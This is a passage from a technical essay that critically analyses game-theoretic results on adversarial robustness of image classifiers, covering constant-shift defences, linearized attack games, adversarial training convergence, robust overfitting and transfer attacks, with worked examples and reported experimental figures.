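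This game would still have a pure equilibrium, because every attack would fail and the gradient attack would therefore trivially remain a best response. The constant shift determines on how many inputs the attacker can succeed, but it doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists.

No real defender could follow this strategy, because it requires knowing the true label, which the classifier is supposed to predict. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that arrives at ε/2. The defender cannot tell from the input whether it started there, with label +1, or the attacker moved it there from −ε/2, where its label was −1.

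This explains why the defender cannot know the side, but not why she must treat all inputs alike. A reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper objected that she could still choose a shift based on where an input lies relative to the boundary. Another pointed out that denoising filters already change each image differently. Rounding pixel values does too, even though it applies the same rule to every image. Wu and colleagues call the constraint "over strict" for the same reason.

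Restricting the defender to a constant shift can leave far more inputs unprotected in high dimensions. Let the +1 region be a cube in 100 dimensions, with every face 3 from the centre, and keep ε at 0.5. Put equally many inputs 0.3 inside the middle of each of the 200 faces. To be safe, an input must be shifted at least 0.2 away from its own face. A constant shift that protects the groups at k mutually perpendicular faces must have length at least 0.2√k, which exceeds ε when k is more than 6. The best constant shift therefore protects 6 of the 200 groups, or 3%. A defender who can choose the shift based on the input's position can protect every group by moving each input 0.5 inwards from its nearest face.

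Pal and Vidal mention the extreme case φ(v\*) = 0, in which the attacker wins on every input. This cannot happen when the budgets are equal and the inputs lie off the boundary, because some shift always protects a positive share of them. With a linear score, the defender can protect at least half by pushing every input towards the side of the more common label. When the boundary has many directions, as in the cube example, she can still lose on almost every input.

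Once the defender can react to the received input, the gradient attack is no longer dominant. In the example with ten inputs, she would know that an input arriving at −0.2 must be positive and one arriving at 0.2 must be negative, so she could shift them by +0.5 and −0.5 and classify all ten correctly. The attacker would do better to send all ten inputs to 0, where she cannot tell them apart and must misclassify at least four. (This assumes that she has to commit to one label. Under the rule for ties, she could otherwise leave them on the boundary, where either label would count as correct.) The constant shift of +0.2 also misclassifies only four, so in this example the extra freedom changes the attack that the equilibrium requires but does not lower the number of errors she has to accept.

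### Defences that shift each input separately

Some defences compute a separate shift for each image they receive. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) proposes shifting the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the label it currently predicts. This usually moves an unattacked image further from the boundary on the correct side. But if an attacker has moved a positive input from 0.3 to −0.2, the classifier predicts −1, and the defence pushes the input further into the wrong region.

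*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) made the same criticism and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. An attack that uses only the predicted label, and so ignores the inflated confidence, reduced accuracy to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

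Hedge Defense, by Wu and colleagues, moves an image to increase the classifier's loss summed over all classes. They reason that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes the score for the true class more stable than the others, so the move should change a wrong prediction more easily than a correct one. In their tests it raised one network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%, but those attacks targeted the network without the defence. Croce and colleagues added attacks designed against the defence. On the strongest network they tried, accuracy was 61.0% with Hedge Defense and 63.0% without it. None of the nine defences in their study clearly improved on a good fixed network, though they still consider the approach promising.

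Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tried a defence closer to the constant shift, adding one learned pattern to every image to protect a fixed network. They found that this was also ineffective against perturbations tailored to each image, and developed patterns for each class instead.

### A cost for attacking brings the cycle back

Fixing the classifier and limiting the defender to a constant shift does not guarantee a pure equilibrium when attacks are penalized. The same ten inputs provide a counterexample. Let the attacker's payoff be the share of labels that change minus the mass penalty, with any λ between 0 and 1.

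Suppose the defender plays +0.25. The positive inputs are safe, so the attacker leaves them at 0.3 and moves only the four negative inputs, say by the full budget to 0.2. The defender can now switch to −0.25. This puts the positive inputs at 0.05 and the negative ones at −0.05, so all ten keep their labels. The attacker responds by moving only the six positive inputs, to −0.2. The defender can then return to +0.25, so that all ten again keep their labels, and the cycle repeats.

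| Defender's shift | Inputs worth moving | Labels changed | A better shift against that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | the four negative | 4 | −0.25, which saves all ten |
| −0.3 to −0.2 | the six positive | 6 | +0.25, which saves all ten |
| between −0.2 and 0.2 | all ten | 10 | +0.5, which saves at least six |
| beyond 0.3 either way | none | 4 or 6 | 0, which saves all ten |

In the last row, the shift is large enough to change one group's labels even without an attack. The table covers every shift within the budget, so this game has no pure equilibrium for any λ between 0 and 1.

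When attacks carry no penalty, the gradient attack prevents the cycle by also moving inputs whose labels it cannot change. If the defender uses a shift of +0.2, moving the six positive inputs changes no labels, but it leaves them at −0.2, where the defender would lose all six by switching to −0.25. The seemingly useless moves in the two-Gaussian example's full shift serve the same purpose.

### When the boundary is not flat

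The payoff depends on the linear approximation f_L, not on f itself, so the theorem holds for f_L however curved the real boundary is. It applies to the real classifier only if the approximation gives the right labels within 2ε of almost every input.

The gradient attack may not be best when the region with a given label is narrow. Let f(x) = 0.4 − |x|, so that inputs between −0.4 and 0.4 have the label +1, and take an input at 0.3 with ε = 0.5. The nearest boundary is on the right, so the gradient attack adds 0.5. If the defender shifts the input by −0.5, the two moves cancel and the input keeps its label. If the attacker subtracts 0.5 instead, the two moves take the input to −0.7, past the other boundary, and the attack succeeds. The best attack depends on the defence, and the argument for a dominant strategy fails.

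Pal and Vidal defend the assumption for networks with ReLU units, whose scores consist of flat pieces. Their boundaries bend only where pieces meet, and those places have zero volume. A reviewer of their paper objected that inputs must avoid everything within 2ε of these places, which could be a large part of the input space. The objection is sound, since on a square with sides of length 6, for example, a third of the boundary is within 1 of a corner. On a ten-dimensional cube of the same width, 97% of the boundary is within 1 of an edge where two faces meet. Summarizing the reviews, the chair also found that the paper had not convincingly justified some of its assumptions.

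The evidence that trained networks are locally linear is mixed. Pal and Vidal reproduce pictures in which a CIFAR-10 network's boundary looks roughly straight around randomly chosen images, and they cite methods that train networks to be more nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their gradient-sign versions were not on the same linear piece, and that the network's slope changed more often in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. Both the robust set and the gradient attack use the slope at the original image, which can differ from the slope at the point where the label changes, though these findings don't prove that a different attack would do better.

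## The matching defence: how it is computed and how it performed

In the locally linear game, the defender's best shift is the one that lies in the robust sets of the largest share of inputs. Finding it exactly requires knowing the whole distribution of inputs, so Pal and Vidal estimate it from a sample and test the estimate on small images of digits and clothes.

### Estimating the shift from a sample

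Each sample input xᵢ gives the defender one linear constraint. The shift v protects xᵢ if

cᵢᵀv + bᵢ ≥ 0, where cᵢ = sgn(f(xᵢ)) · ∇f(xᵢ) and bᵢ = |f(xᵢ)| − ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂.

The vector cᵢ points away from the linearized boundary, and bᵢ is negative if the input's distance from that boundary is less than the budget. The shifts that satisfy one constraint fill a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. With n inputs, the defender wants a shift of length at most ε that lies in as many of the n half-spaces as possible. If no bᵢ is negative, the zero shift satisfies every constraint and she needs no defence.

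The defender can find the answer on a drawing when there are one or two inputs, but with thousands, the planes cut the set of allowed shifts into too many regions to check one by one. A reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper pointed out that maximizing the number of linear constraints that hold at the same time is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Pal and Vidal settle for an approximation. The count of satisfied constraints jumps whenever v enters or leaves a half-space and is flat everywhere else, so its slope gives no hint about which way to move v. They replace each constraint's contribution to the count with a clipped linear function:

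min(max(0, cᵢᵀv + bᵢ), 1)

This is 0 while the constraint is violated, then rises linearly and stops at 1. It never exceeds the true contribution, so its average over the sample is a lower bound on the share of protected inputs. Projected gradient ascent then improves v in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average fastest. If a step makes v longer than ε, the procedure shortens it to length ε.

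This procedure can stop at a poor shift. In the earlier example with ten inputs, ε is 0.5, the six positive inputs contribute only if v is above 0.2, and the four negative ones only if v is below −0.2. The outcome depends on where the ascent starts:

| Starting shift | Final shift | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | unchanged | at most 6, usually 0 |
| below −0.2 | −0.5 | 4 |

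The clipped function is flat wherever a constraint is violated, so an ascent that starts at zero never moves. Only inputs that v already protects by a small margin affect the next step, so unprotected inputs become protected only by chance.

The scale of f also affects the optimization. Multiplying f by 100 doesn't change any label or robust set, but it makes the sloping part of each function 100 times steeper and narrower, so fewer inputs affect each update to v. Pal and Vidal don't give a starting point or step size, and they leave a guarantee on the optimization error to future work.

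### How many samples the estimate needs

Suppose the defender could solve the sample problem exactly. Her shift would then be the best one for the sample, but perhaps not for new inputs. Let φₙ(v) be the share of sample inputs that v protects. Pal and Vidal bound its largest difference from the true share φ(v) over all allowed shifts. On average over samples, it is at most

4√(m log n / n),

where m is the number of coordinates of an input and log is the natural logarithm.

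The bound comes from counting regions. Within one region between the planes, every shift protects the same sample inputs, so the number of regions limits how many different subsets the defender can protect. In two dimensions, n lines make at most (n² + n + 2)/2 regions, or 7 for three lines. In m dimensions, the number grows like nᵐ. The more subsets the defender can choose from, the more likely one of them looks good by chance. By a standard result from learning theory, the expected largest error is at most 2√(2 log S / n) for S subsets. Substituting nᵐ for S gives a value smaller than the bound stated above.

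For fixed m, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Pal and Vidal conclude that efficient learning from finite samples is possible. For the images they used, however, the bound is empty. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a pair of digits has about 12,000 training images, so the bound is

4√(784 × 9.39 / 12,000) ≈ 3.1.

The bound of 3.1 on the largest error is uninformative, because two shares between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The bound on the defender's loss from using the estimated shift is twice as large, about 6.3, because the sample may both overstate how well her chosen shift performs and understate how well the best shift performs. Counting the regions more carefully lowers the 3.1 only to about 1.4. With the original formula, she would need about 150,000 images to bring the error bound below 1, and about 21 million to bring it down to 0.1.

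The true error could still be small. For instance, if all the gradients lay in the same ten-dimensional subspace, only ten coordinates of v would matter and the bound would be 0.35. Pal and Vidal report faster convergence in their experiments than the bound implies, and suggest that newer tools from learning theory could tighten the bound.

The same reviewer found it unsurprising that the average error converges, and asked how likely a given estimate is to be good. The paper mostly answers this question. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity is likely to stray from its mean when no single sample affects it much. It implies that when n is 12,000, the probability that the largest error exceeds its own average by more than 0.02 is below 0.01%. An unlucky sample is therefore a minor concern, and the weak part of the result is the bound on that average.

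A defender can measure how well her chosen shift v works without using the bound, by counting how many of 2,000 fresh images it protects. This estimates φ(v) to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show whether a much better shift exists.

### Results on the linearized classifier

Pal and Vidal trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLU units to tell two classes apart, for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and the 45 in Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. The perturbation budget was ε = 4 in Euclidean length.

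The experiments compared the gradient attack with an iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated steps, recomputing the gradient at each new point and moving back within the budget of the original image if a step exceeds it. The version tested takes ten steps, each as long as the full budget. This is coarse, since PGD normally uses much shorter steps.

The table shows the mean "approximate accuracy" over the 45 pairs. It is computed by applying the attack and the shift to an image and checking whether the label changes under the linear approximation f_L around that image, rather than under the network itself.

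| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| gradient attack | none | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| gradient attack | estimated shift | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| PGD | none | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| PGD | estimated shift | 94.0% | 90.3% |

The estimated shift raises accuracy under the gradient attack by 18 percentage points on MNIST and 20 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains were not guaranteed, because the theorem shows only that the best shift does at least as well as no shift, and the ascent might not have found the best shift.

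In the table, the gradient attack does more damage than PGD with or without the defence, which Pal and Vidal also take as support for the theory. But the scoring rule guarantees this result, because no attack can beat the gradient attack on the linearized classifier.

Pal and Vidal report a variance with each mean, such as 14.2 for the mean of 71.2%. This figure is more likely a standard deviation. Accuracy in that row is 94.5% for the pair of digits 0 and 1, so if the variance were 14.2, the accuracies for the other 44 pairs would have to be almost equal to each other.

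### Results on the real network

For the pair 0 and 1, Pal and Vidal also report the accuracy of the actual network.

| Attack | Defence | Real network | Linearized classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| gradient attack | none | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| gradient attack | estimated shift | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| PGD | none | 47.7% | 85.6% |
| PGD | estimated shift | 75.1% | 99.1% |

On the real network, PGD is the stronger attack, by 15 points without the defence and by 20 with it. An attacker who plays the gradient attack against the shift would gain by switching to PGD, so the gradient attack and the shift are not an equilibrium there. This does not contradict the lemma that makes the gradient attack optimal, as one reviewer thought, because the lemma is about f_L. But the results show that we can infer little from the lemma about this network at this budget.

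The accuracies under the two attacks on the linearized classifier, 48.3% and 85.6%, also give a rough measure of how far the network is from linear. If the network's gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, each step of PGD would point the same way, both attacks would produce the same perturbed image, and the two accuracies would be equal. The difference means that for about 37% of the images, the gradient changed direction so much during the attack that PGD's final direction no longer crosses the linearized boundary. Another reviewer objected to the 37.9-point gap between PGD's two undefended scores and concluded that a payoff defined on f_L may not mean much. The reviewer still held this view after the discussion with Pal and Vidal.

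The shift helps on the real network, adding 33 points under the gradient attack and 27 under PGD. The gain may be this large because the boundary runs much closer to one digit than to the other, so one constant shift can move the closer digit away from it without endangering the other. This is a guess, because Pal and Vidal don't report results by digit.

Pal and Vidal computed both attacks on the undefended network and added the shift afterwards, so neither attack took the defence into account. Ignoring the defence does not weaken the attack in the linearized game, but it can weaken it a lot when the boundary is curved. The attacker knows the defender's strategy and could easily use it. Adding the same v to every image is equivalent to changing some fixed constants in the network's first layer, so he could run ordinary PGD on the changed network. The 75.1% is therefore probably too high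 as an estimate of accuracy against an informed attacker. Croce and colleagues' tests of other defences support this concern, since accuracy fell once the attack targeted the defence.

The results also omit accuracy on unattacked images when the shift is applied. A shift of length 4 could cause the classifier to mislabel some of them, as happened with 12.1% of inputs in the two-Gaussian version of this game.

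### How far trained networks are linear

The CIFAR-10 pictures that Pal and Vidal offer as evidence of local linearity come from a 2016 book chapter by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow. Each picture shows a two-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional input space, with the gradient attack's direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The slice extends ε in each direction, but the theorem requires the linear approximation to hold up to 2ε. Pal and Vidal claim only that the assumption partially holds for real classifiers.

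Besides the objection about corners of the boundary, a reviewer raised the case of two parallel boundaries with one class between them. If they are less than 2ε apart, every point between them is within ε of at least one boundary, so no shift can make an input there safe. The linearized classifier includes only the nearer boundary, so its robust set for such an input is never empty. Approximate accuracy can therefore count an input as protected when no shift could protect it.

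More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the budget and on how the network was trained. The closest evidence to Pal and Vidal's setting comes from Johnson and Rim's *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). They trained MNIST networks with a penalty derived from a local linear description of the network, without searching for attacks. These networks were as robust as those trained on three-step PGD attacks for budgets up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and as robust as those trained on 40-step attacks up to 1.2%. They were less robust at larger budgets, which Johnson and Rim consider consistent with perturbations leaving the region where the linear description applies.

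If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, and 2% of that is roughly 0.2. Pal and Vidal's budget of 4 is about twenty times larger. This comparison is indirect because the penalty could fail at larger budgets for other reasons, but it is consistent with the large gap between the two columns for the digits 0 and 1.

Networks trained on attacked images can be much closer to linear. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on gradient-sign attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. While training went well, the cosine between the single-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack was 0.82 (1 means the same direction). It then dropped to 0.00 within 100 training batches. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

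Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe the loss around an image as approximately "semilinear" before the collapse, when the single-step attack and PGD do similar damage. After the collapse, the loss bends sharply even along the direction of the single-step attack. One collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, made many errors after steps of 2/255 but few after steps of 6/255. This could not happen if the score were linear, because lengthening a step that crosses the decision boundary would only move the input further past the boundary.

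The budget at which this happens varies. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a network trained from scratch on gradient-sign attacks ended with almost no accuracy under PGD at ε = 8. Training stayed stable up to ε = 12 when it instead adjusted a small part of an already trained network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) relaxes the assumption of linearity and reports that the loss becomes locally convex within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Convexity implies that some worst perturbation uses the whole budget, but not that this perturbation follows the gradient at the original image, which Pal and Vidal's lemma requires.

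ReLU networks can also become simpler during training. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measured how densely the bends of a small network lie around 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, the density dropped as robustness to attacks rose. They connect this to earlier findings that such networks become flat near the data while the bends gather around the decision boundary. An attacker has to cross that boundary, so although the drop in density seems to favour the linear model, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to where the label changes.

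### How Gaussian smoothing differs

When the decision boundary is flat, the usual randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, does not change the classifier's predictions. The Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy copies always fall on the same side of the boundary as the input.

In the ten-input example, the gradient attack moves the positive inputs to −0.2 and the negative ones to 0.2, and the vote misclassifies all ten. A single noisy copy with a standard deviation of 0.5 crosses back over zero with probability Φ(−0.4) = 34%, which corrects 3.4 labels on average. The constant shift of +0.2 corrects six, so within their model, Pal and Vidal are right to recommend fitting the shift to the classifier.

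Gaussian smoothing is useful when the decision boundary is not flat. Suppose a classifier labels every number +1 except those between 0.30 and 0.32, and an input of class +1 sits at 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the input into that interval. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lands in the interval less than 2% of the time, so the smoothed classifier still returns +1 wherever the attacker moves the input. A constant shift between −0.18 and 0.5 fails, because an attacker who knows the shift can choose a move that still puts the shifted input in the interval.

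Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if noisy copies of an input get the majority label with probability p, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the majority label, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, that distance is about 0.5. The result holds for any two-class classifier, however curved its boundary, but the defender has to run the classifier many times on each input to estimate p. The constant shift needs only one run, but its guarantee covers only the linearized classifier.

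## What the results imply for adversarial training and transferable attacks

A constant shift leaves the classifier as it is. Adversarial training, the most common defence in practice, changes the classifier instead by repeating two steps:

1. Attack the current model on the training data.
2. Update the model so that it labels the attacked data correctly.

If the attack and training steps were both fully optimized, each attack would be a best response to the current model, and each new model would be a best response to the latest attack. A model and an attack that no longer changed from round to round would then form a pure equilibrium. In practice, developers approximate both steps. They typically attack a small batch of images with about ten iterations of PGD, take one gradient step on the model's weights, and move on to the next batch.

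Pinot and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence, and that an attack designed to succeed against any classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier. The theorem alone does not imply either conclusion.

### The best classifier need not be part of an equilibrium

The first conclusion rests on the idea that adversarial training works fully only if the training attack is still optimal after training. When attacks carry a penalty, Theorem 1 rules this out, because a different attack is always best against the retrained model. The round of attack and response in the two-Gaussian example showed this.

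But a defender who wants the lowest possible risk doesn't need an equilibrium. She is the leader in a Stackelberg game, which means she commits to a classifier first and the attacker then reacts to it. Her best choice is the classifier with the lowest risk after the attacker's best response, and such a classifier can exist even when no equilibrium does.

The two-Gaussian example with the mass penalty is such a case. The attacker can profitably move a share of inputs equal to the worst-case risk minus the error rate without an attack. The earlier formula for his highest penalized risk therefore becomes

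λ · (error rate without an attack) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case risk).

The threshold at 0 has the lowest standard risk, because it is the Bayes classifier, and also the lowest worst-case risk. It is therefore the best deterministic first move for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 its penalized risk is 0.234, and no other deterministic classifier can guarantee a lower one.

Whether a "perfect defence" exists thus depends on the definition. No classifier is the best response to every attack. This holds even when attacks carry no penalty, since the relabelled classifier beats the threshold classifier against attack A. However, Theorem 1 does not rule out a classifier with the lowest worst-case risk.

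The theorem reveals a problem with the training procedure. In the earlier round of responses, the defender already had the best classifier, the threshold at 0, but gave it up because another classifier did better against the latest attack.

The theorem by Liu and colleagues guarantees an optimal first move without requiring convexity, which makes it more relevant to neural networks than any equilibrium result, but it doesn't show how to find that move.

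### When an equilibrium exists but training does not reach it

Adversarial training can fail to converge even when a pure equilibrium exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. In their game, the attacker may change each feature of an input by up to ε without penalty. The defender chooses one weight per feature to minimize the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx) plus a penalty on large weights. Given the label y, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ.

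A feature is "non-robust" if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then move each class's mean to zero or past it. Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and a budget of 0.02:

- If its weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. The class +1 mean moves from 0.01 to −0.01, so the retrained model gives the feature a zero or negative weight.
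- If its weight is negative, he does the opposite. The class +1 mean moves to 0.03, and the retrained model gives the feature a zero or positive weight.

The attacker starts from the clean data each time, so the two cases can alternate forever. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, their means are below ε/2, their variances are bounded, and the weight penalty is large enough.

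Yet the game has a pure equilibrium. The attacker moves each robust feature by the full budget towards the other class, but moves each non-robust feature only far enough to give both classes a mean of zero. A non-robust feature is then useless to a linear classifier, so the defender gives it zero weight. The attacker's payoff then doesn't depend on how he moves that feature, so he has no reason to change his attack. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. The equilibrium attack is not unique, partly because some inputs have zero loss whatever the attacker does.

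As with the full shift in the two-Gaussian example, the equilibrium depends on perturbations that gain the attacker nothing. Adversarial training omits these perturbations because its attack, −yε·sign(w), does not change features with zero weight. If training reached the equilibrium classifier, which gives the non-robust features zero weight, the next attack would leave those features at their original means, and the retrained model could start using them again.

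### Training against the attacker's reaction

The remedy that Balcan and colleagues study, optimal adversarial training, puts the attack formula into the loss before minimizing it:

max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁), plus the same penalty on large weights.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defender now accounts for how the attack will respond to her weights, as a Stackelberg leader does. Each unit of weight on feature i raises the expression inside the loss by ε but lowers it by at most |μᵢ| on average. The defender therefore does best to give non-robust features zero weight, and minimizing this loss gives the equilibrium classifier.

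In a synthetic test, one feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 others had mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The adversary's perturbation budget was 0.02.

| Training method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| alternating | 100% | 0% |
| optimal adversarial training | 70% | 70% |

The alternating method's weights kept fluctuating, and it kept using the weak features, which together identify the class almost perfectly in the absence of an attack. These numbers do not meet the condition of the non-convergence theorem for any weight penalty, so the problem seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

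The second test used a linear classifier on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with 8,000 training images, a maximum-norm budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps between attacks. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the remedy and 20% with the alternating method. These fell to about 50% and 0% at a budget of 96/255, and both were 0% at 128/255.

With one gradient step between attacks, the two methods did about equally well, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. With two steps, the accuracy of the alternating method fell by 10 percentage points, and with three it was almost 20 points lower.

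The one-step result holds because both methods take the same first gradient step. Just after the attacker has responded to w, the gradient of the hinge loss for an example with positive loss is −yx + ε·sign(w) under either method. Later steps differ because the alternating method keeps training against an attack computed for earlier weights. Ordinary adversarial training of neural networks usually computes a new attack for each gradient step, so it resembles the remedy more than full best responses. The non-convergence theorem is therefore weak evidence against it.

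However, small steps do not help with every payoff. When the payoff is the error rate, moving the threshold in the two-Gaussian example from 0 to −0.01 lowers the error against attack A, even though it slightly raises the worst-case risk.

The definition of a non-robust feature also depends on the classifier being linear. Balcan and colleagues point out that two classes can have the same mean on a feature but distributions so different in shape that no small perturbation makes them alike. A nonlinear classifier could use that feature safely. Conversely, a feature whose class means are 2.1ε apart counts as robust, even though an attack can make the two distributions almost coincide.

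### Robust overfitting

Neural networks also overfit during adversarial training. At some point, their accuracy under attack starts to fall on new images while it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it usually begins just after the developer reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain robust overfitting as a game between the training algorithm and the attacker in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. At a high learning rate, the network cannot memorize the patterns that the attacker adds, and accuracy under attack stays roughly level. After the learning rate drops, the network can fit small details around each training image. It learns to give attacked training images their original labels, but in doing so it learns false associations that an attacker can exploit on new images.

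To test this, they collected attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60. With a constant learning rate, the network still got fewer than 25% of them right from epoch 150 onwards, but when the rate dropped, it learned to label most of them correctly. Larger drops also caused more overfitting. Overfitting increased with the strength of the training attack up to a budget of about 10/255 and then decreased, which fits the idea that a strong enough attacker can keep up with the network.

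Their remedy, ReBAT, reduces the learning rate less and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past versions. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, at the checkpoint that did best on validation images and at the end of training.

| Network | Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | standard adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% |
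| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | standard adversarial training | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | 54.78% | 54.80% |

The experiments support memorization as a cause, but Wang and colleagues use "balance" to mean that the accuracy curve is flat, and they do not show that each side is playing a best response to the other. Robust overfitting is not evidence for Theorem 1, because it is a gap between performance on training data and on new data, and no such gap exists when the distribution is known, as the theorem assumes.

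Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited training sample. In their game, the attacker can also change the weight of each training example, which represents the difference between the sample and the true distribution. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from a peak of 51.95% to 48.58% at the end of training with their method, and from 52.91% to 45.16% with standard adversarial training. Their method loses less accuracy when training runs too long, but standard training did slightly better when stopped at its best point.

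Another response is to give up the zero-sum assumption. A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the two players should have different objectives, because the developer minimizes a surrogate loss while the attacker wants to raise the error rate itself. It reports that the resulting algorithm, BETA, has competitive robustness on CIFAR-10 and avoids robust overfitting.

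### Attacks that have to work on every classifier

The second conclusion of Pinot and colleagues concerns transferable attacks, which succeed against many classifiers. They model such an attack with the attacker-first order of play and state, as a consequence of Theorem 1, that

sup_φ inf_h R_λ(h, φ) < inf_h sup_φ R_λ(h, φ).

The missing equilibrium implies this if both optima are attained. Suppose some attack φ\* attains the left value, some classifier h\* attains the right value, and both values equal v. Then

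v = inf_h R_λ(h, φ\*) ≤ R_λ(h\*, φ\*) ≤ sup_φ R_λ(h\*, φ) = v.

All the terms in this line must be equal, so h\* and φ\* are best responses to each other. So if no equilibrium exists, the two values must differ.

The argument fails if the optima are not attained. For example, suppose the defender picks a positive number and loses that amount, whatever the attacker does. The value is 0 in either order of play, but there is no equilibrium because the defender could always have picked a smaller number. Optima can be missing in the classifier game too. Under the norm penalty, the defender has no best response to the attack that moves inputs exactly onto the threshold at 0.

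Under the mass penalty, it is enough for the defender to have an optimal first move h\*. If some attacks guaranteed almost v against every classifier, they would also earn almost v against h\*. Every input that an attack handles worse than a best response would costs the attacker at least λ or 1 − λ, whichever is smaller, so these attacks could mishandle only a few inputs. Nearly all the class +1 inputs would still leave the attackable strip, and relabelling part of it would lower the error rate by a fixed amount. The attacks could therefore not guarantee almost v. (If h\* has no boundary, the best response is not to attack, and the defender gains by switching to a better classifier for unperturbed inputs.)

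The gap is easy to bound in the two-Gaussian example. Let λ = 0.5, and take two classifiers with thresholds at −0.25 and 0.25. The table shows the highest payoff that any attack can achieve on a class +1 input, averaged over the two classifiers.

| Position of the class +1 input | Share of class +1 | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.25 | 10.6% | 1 |
| between −0.25 and 0.25 | 12.1% | 0.5 |
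| above 0.25 | 77.3% | 0 |

The adversary can move an input above 0.25 only to places where at most one of the classifiers mislabels it, so the penalty cancels the average gain of 0.5. One classifier already mislabels an input in the middle row, so moving it to where both are wrong adds only 0.5, which the penalty again cancels.

The average is 0.166 over class +1 and, by symmetry, over class −1. So if the attacker commits to an attack first, at least one of the two thresholds keeps his payoff at or below 0.166. If he moves second, he can get at least 0.234 against any deterministic classifier. The strict inequality therefore holds here, but it fails at λ = 0, where the full shift guarantees him 0.309 whether he moves first or second.

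The inequality compares what an attacker can guarantee, so it does not imply the claim in Pinot and colleagues' introduction that a transferable attack is never the best attack on a particular classifier. The attacker-first order is also a model of transfer that is harsh on the attacker, since it lets the defender choose her classifier after seeing the attack. Real attackers often face models whose owners have never seen the attack.

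### Transfer attacks on real image classifiers

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how well attacks transfer between real models and uses the results as payoffs in a finite game. The attacker cannot query the target model, so he designs perturbations on a substitute, called a surrogate. He chooses either an ordinary surrogate or a defended one, which is trained or built to withstand attacks. The defender makes the same choice for the target. The study covers nine attacks and 181 models, with maximum-norm budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

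The table shows the average error rate under VNI-FGSM, an iterated relative of the gradient-sign attack.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, there is a pure equilibrium in which the attacker's surrogate and the defender's target are both defended models. Switching to an undefended surrogate would lower the attacker's success rate to 15.68%, and switching to an undefended target would raise the defender's error rate to 29.82%. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because attacks carry no penalty here and each player has only two options.

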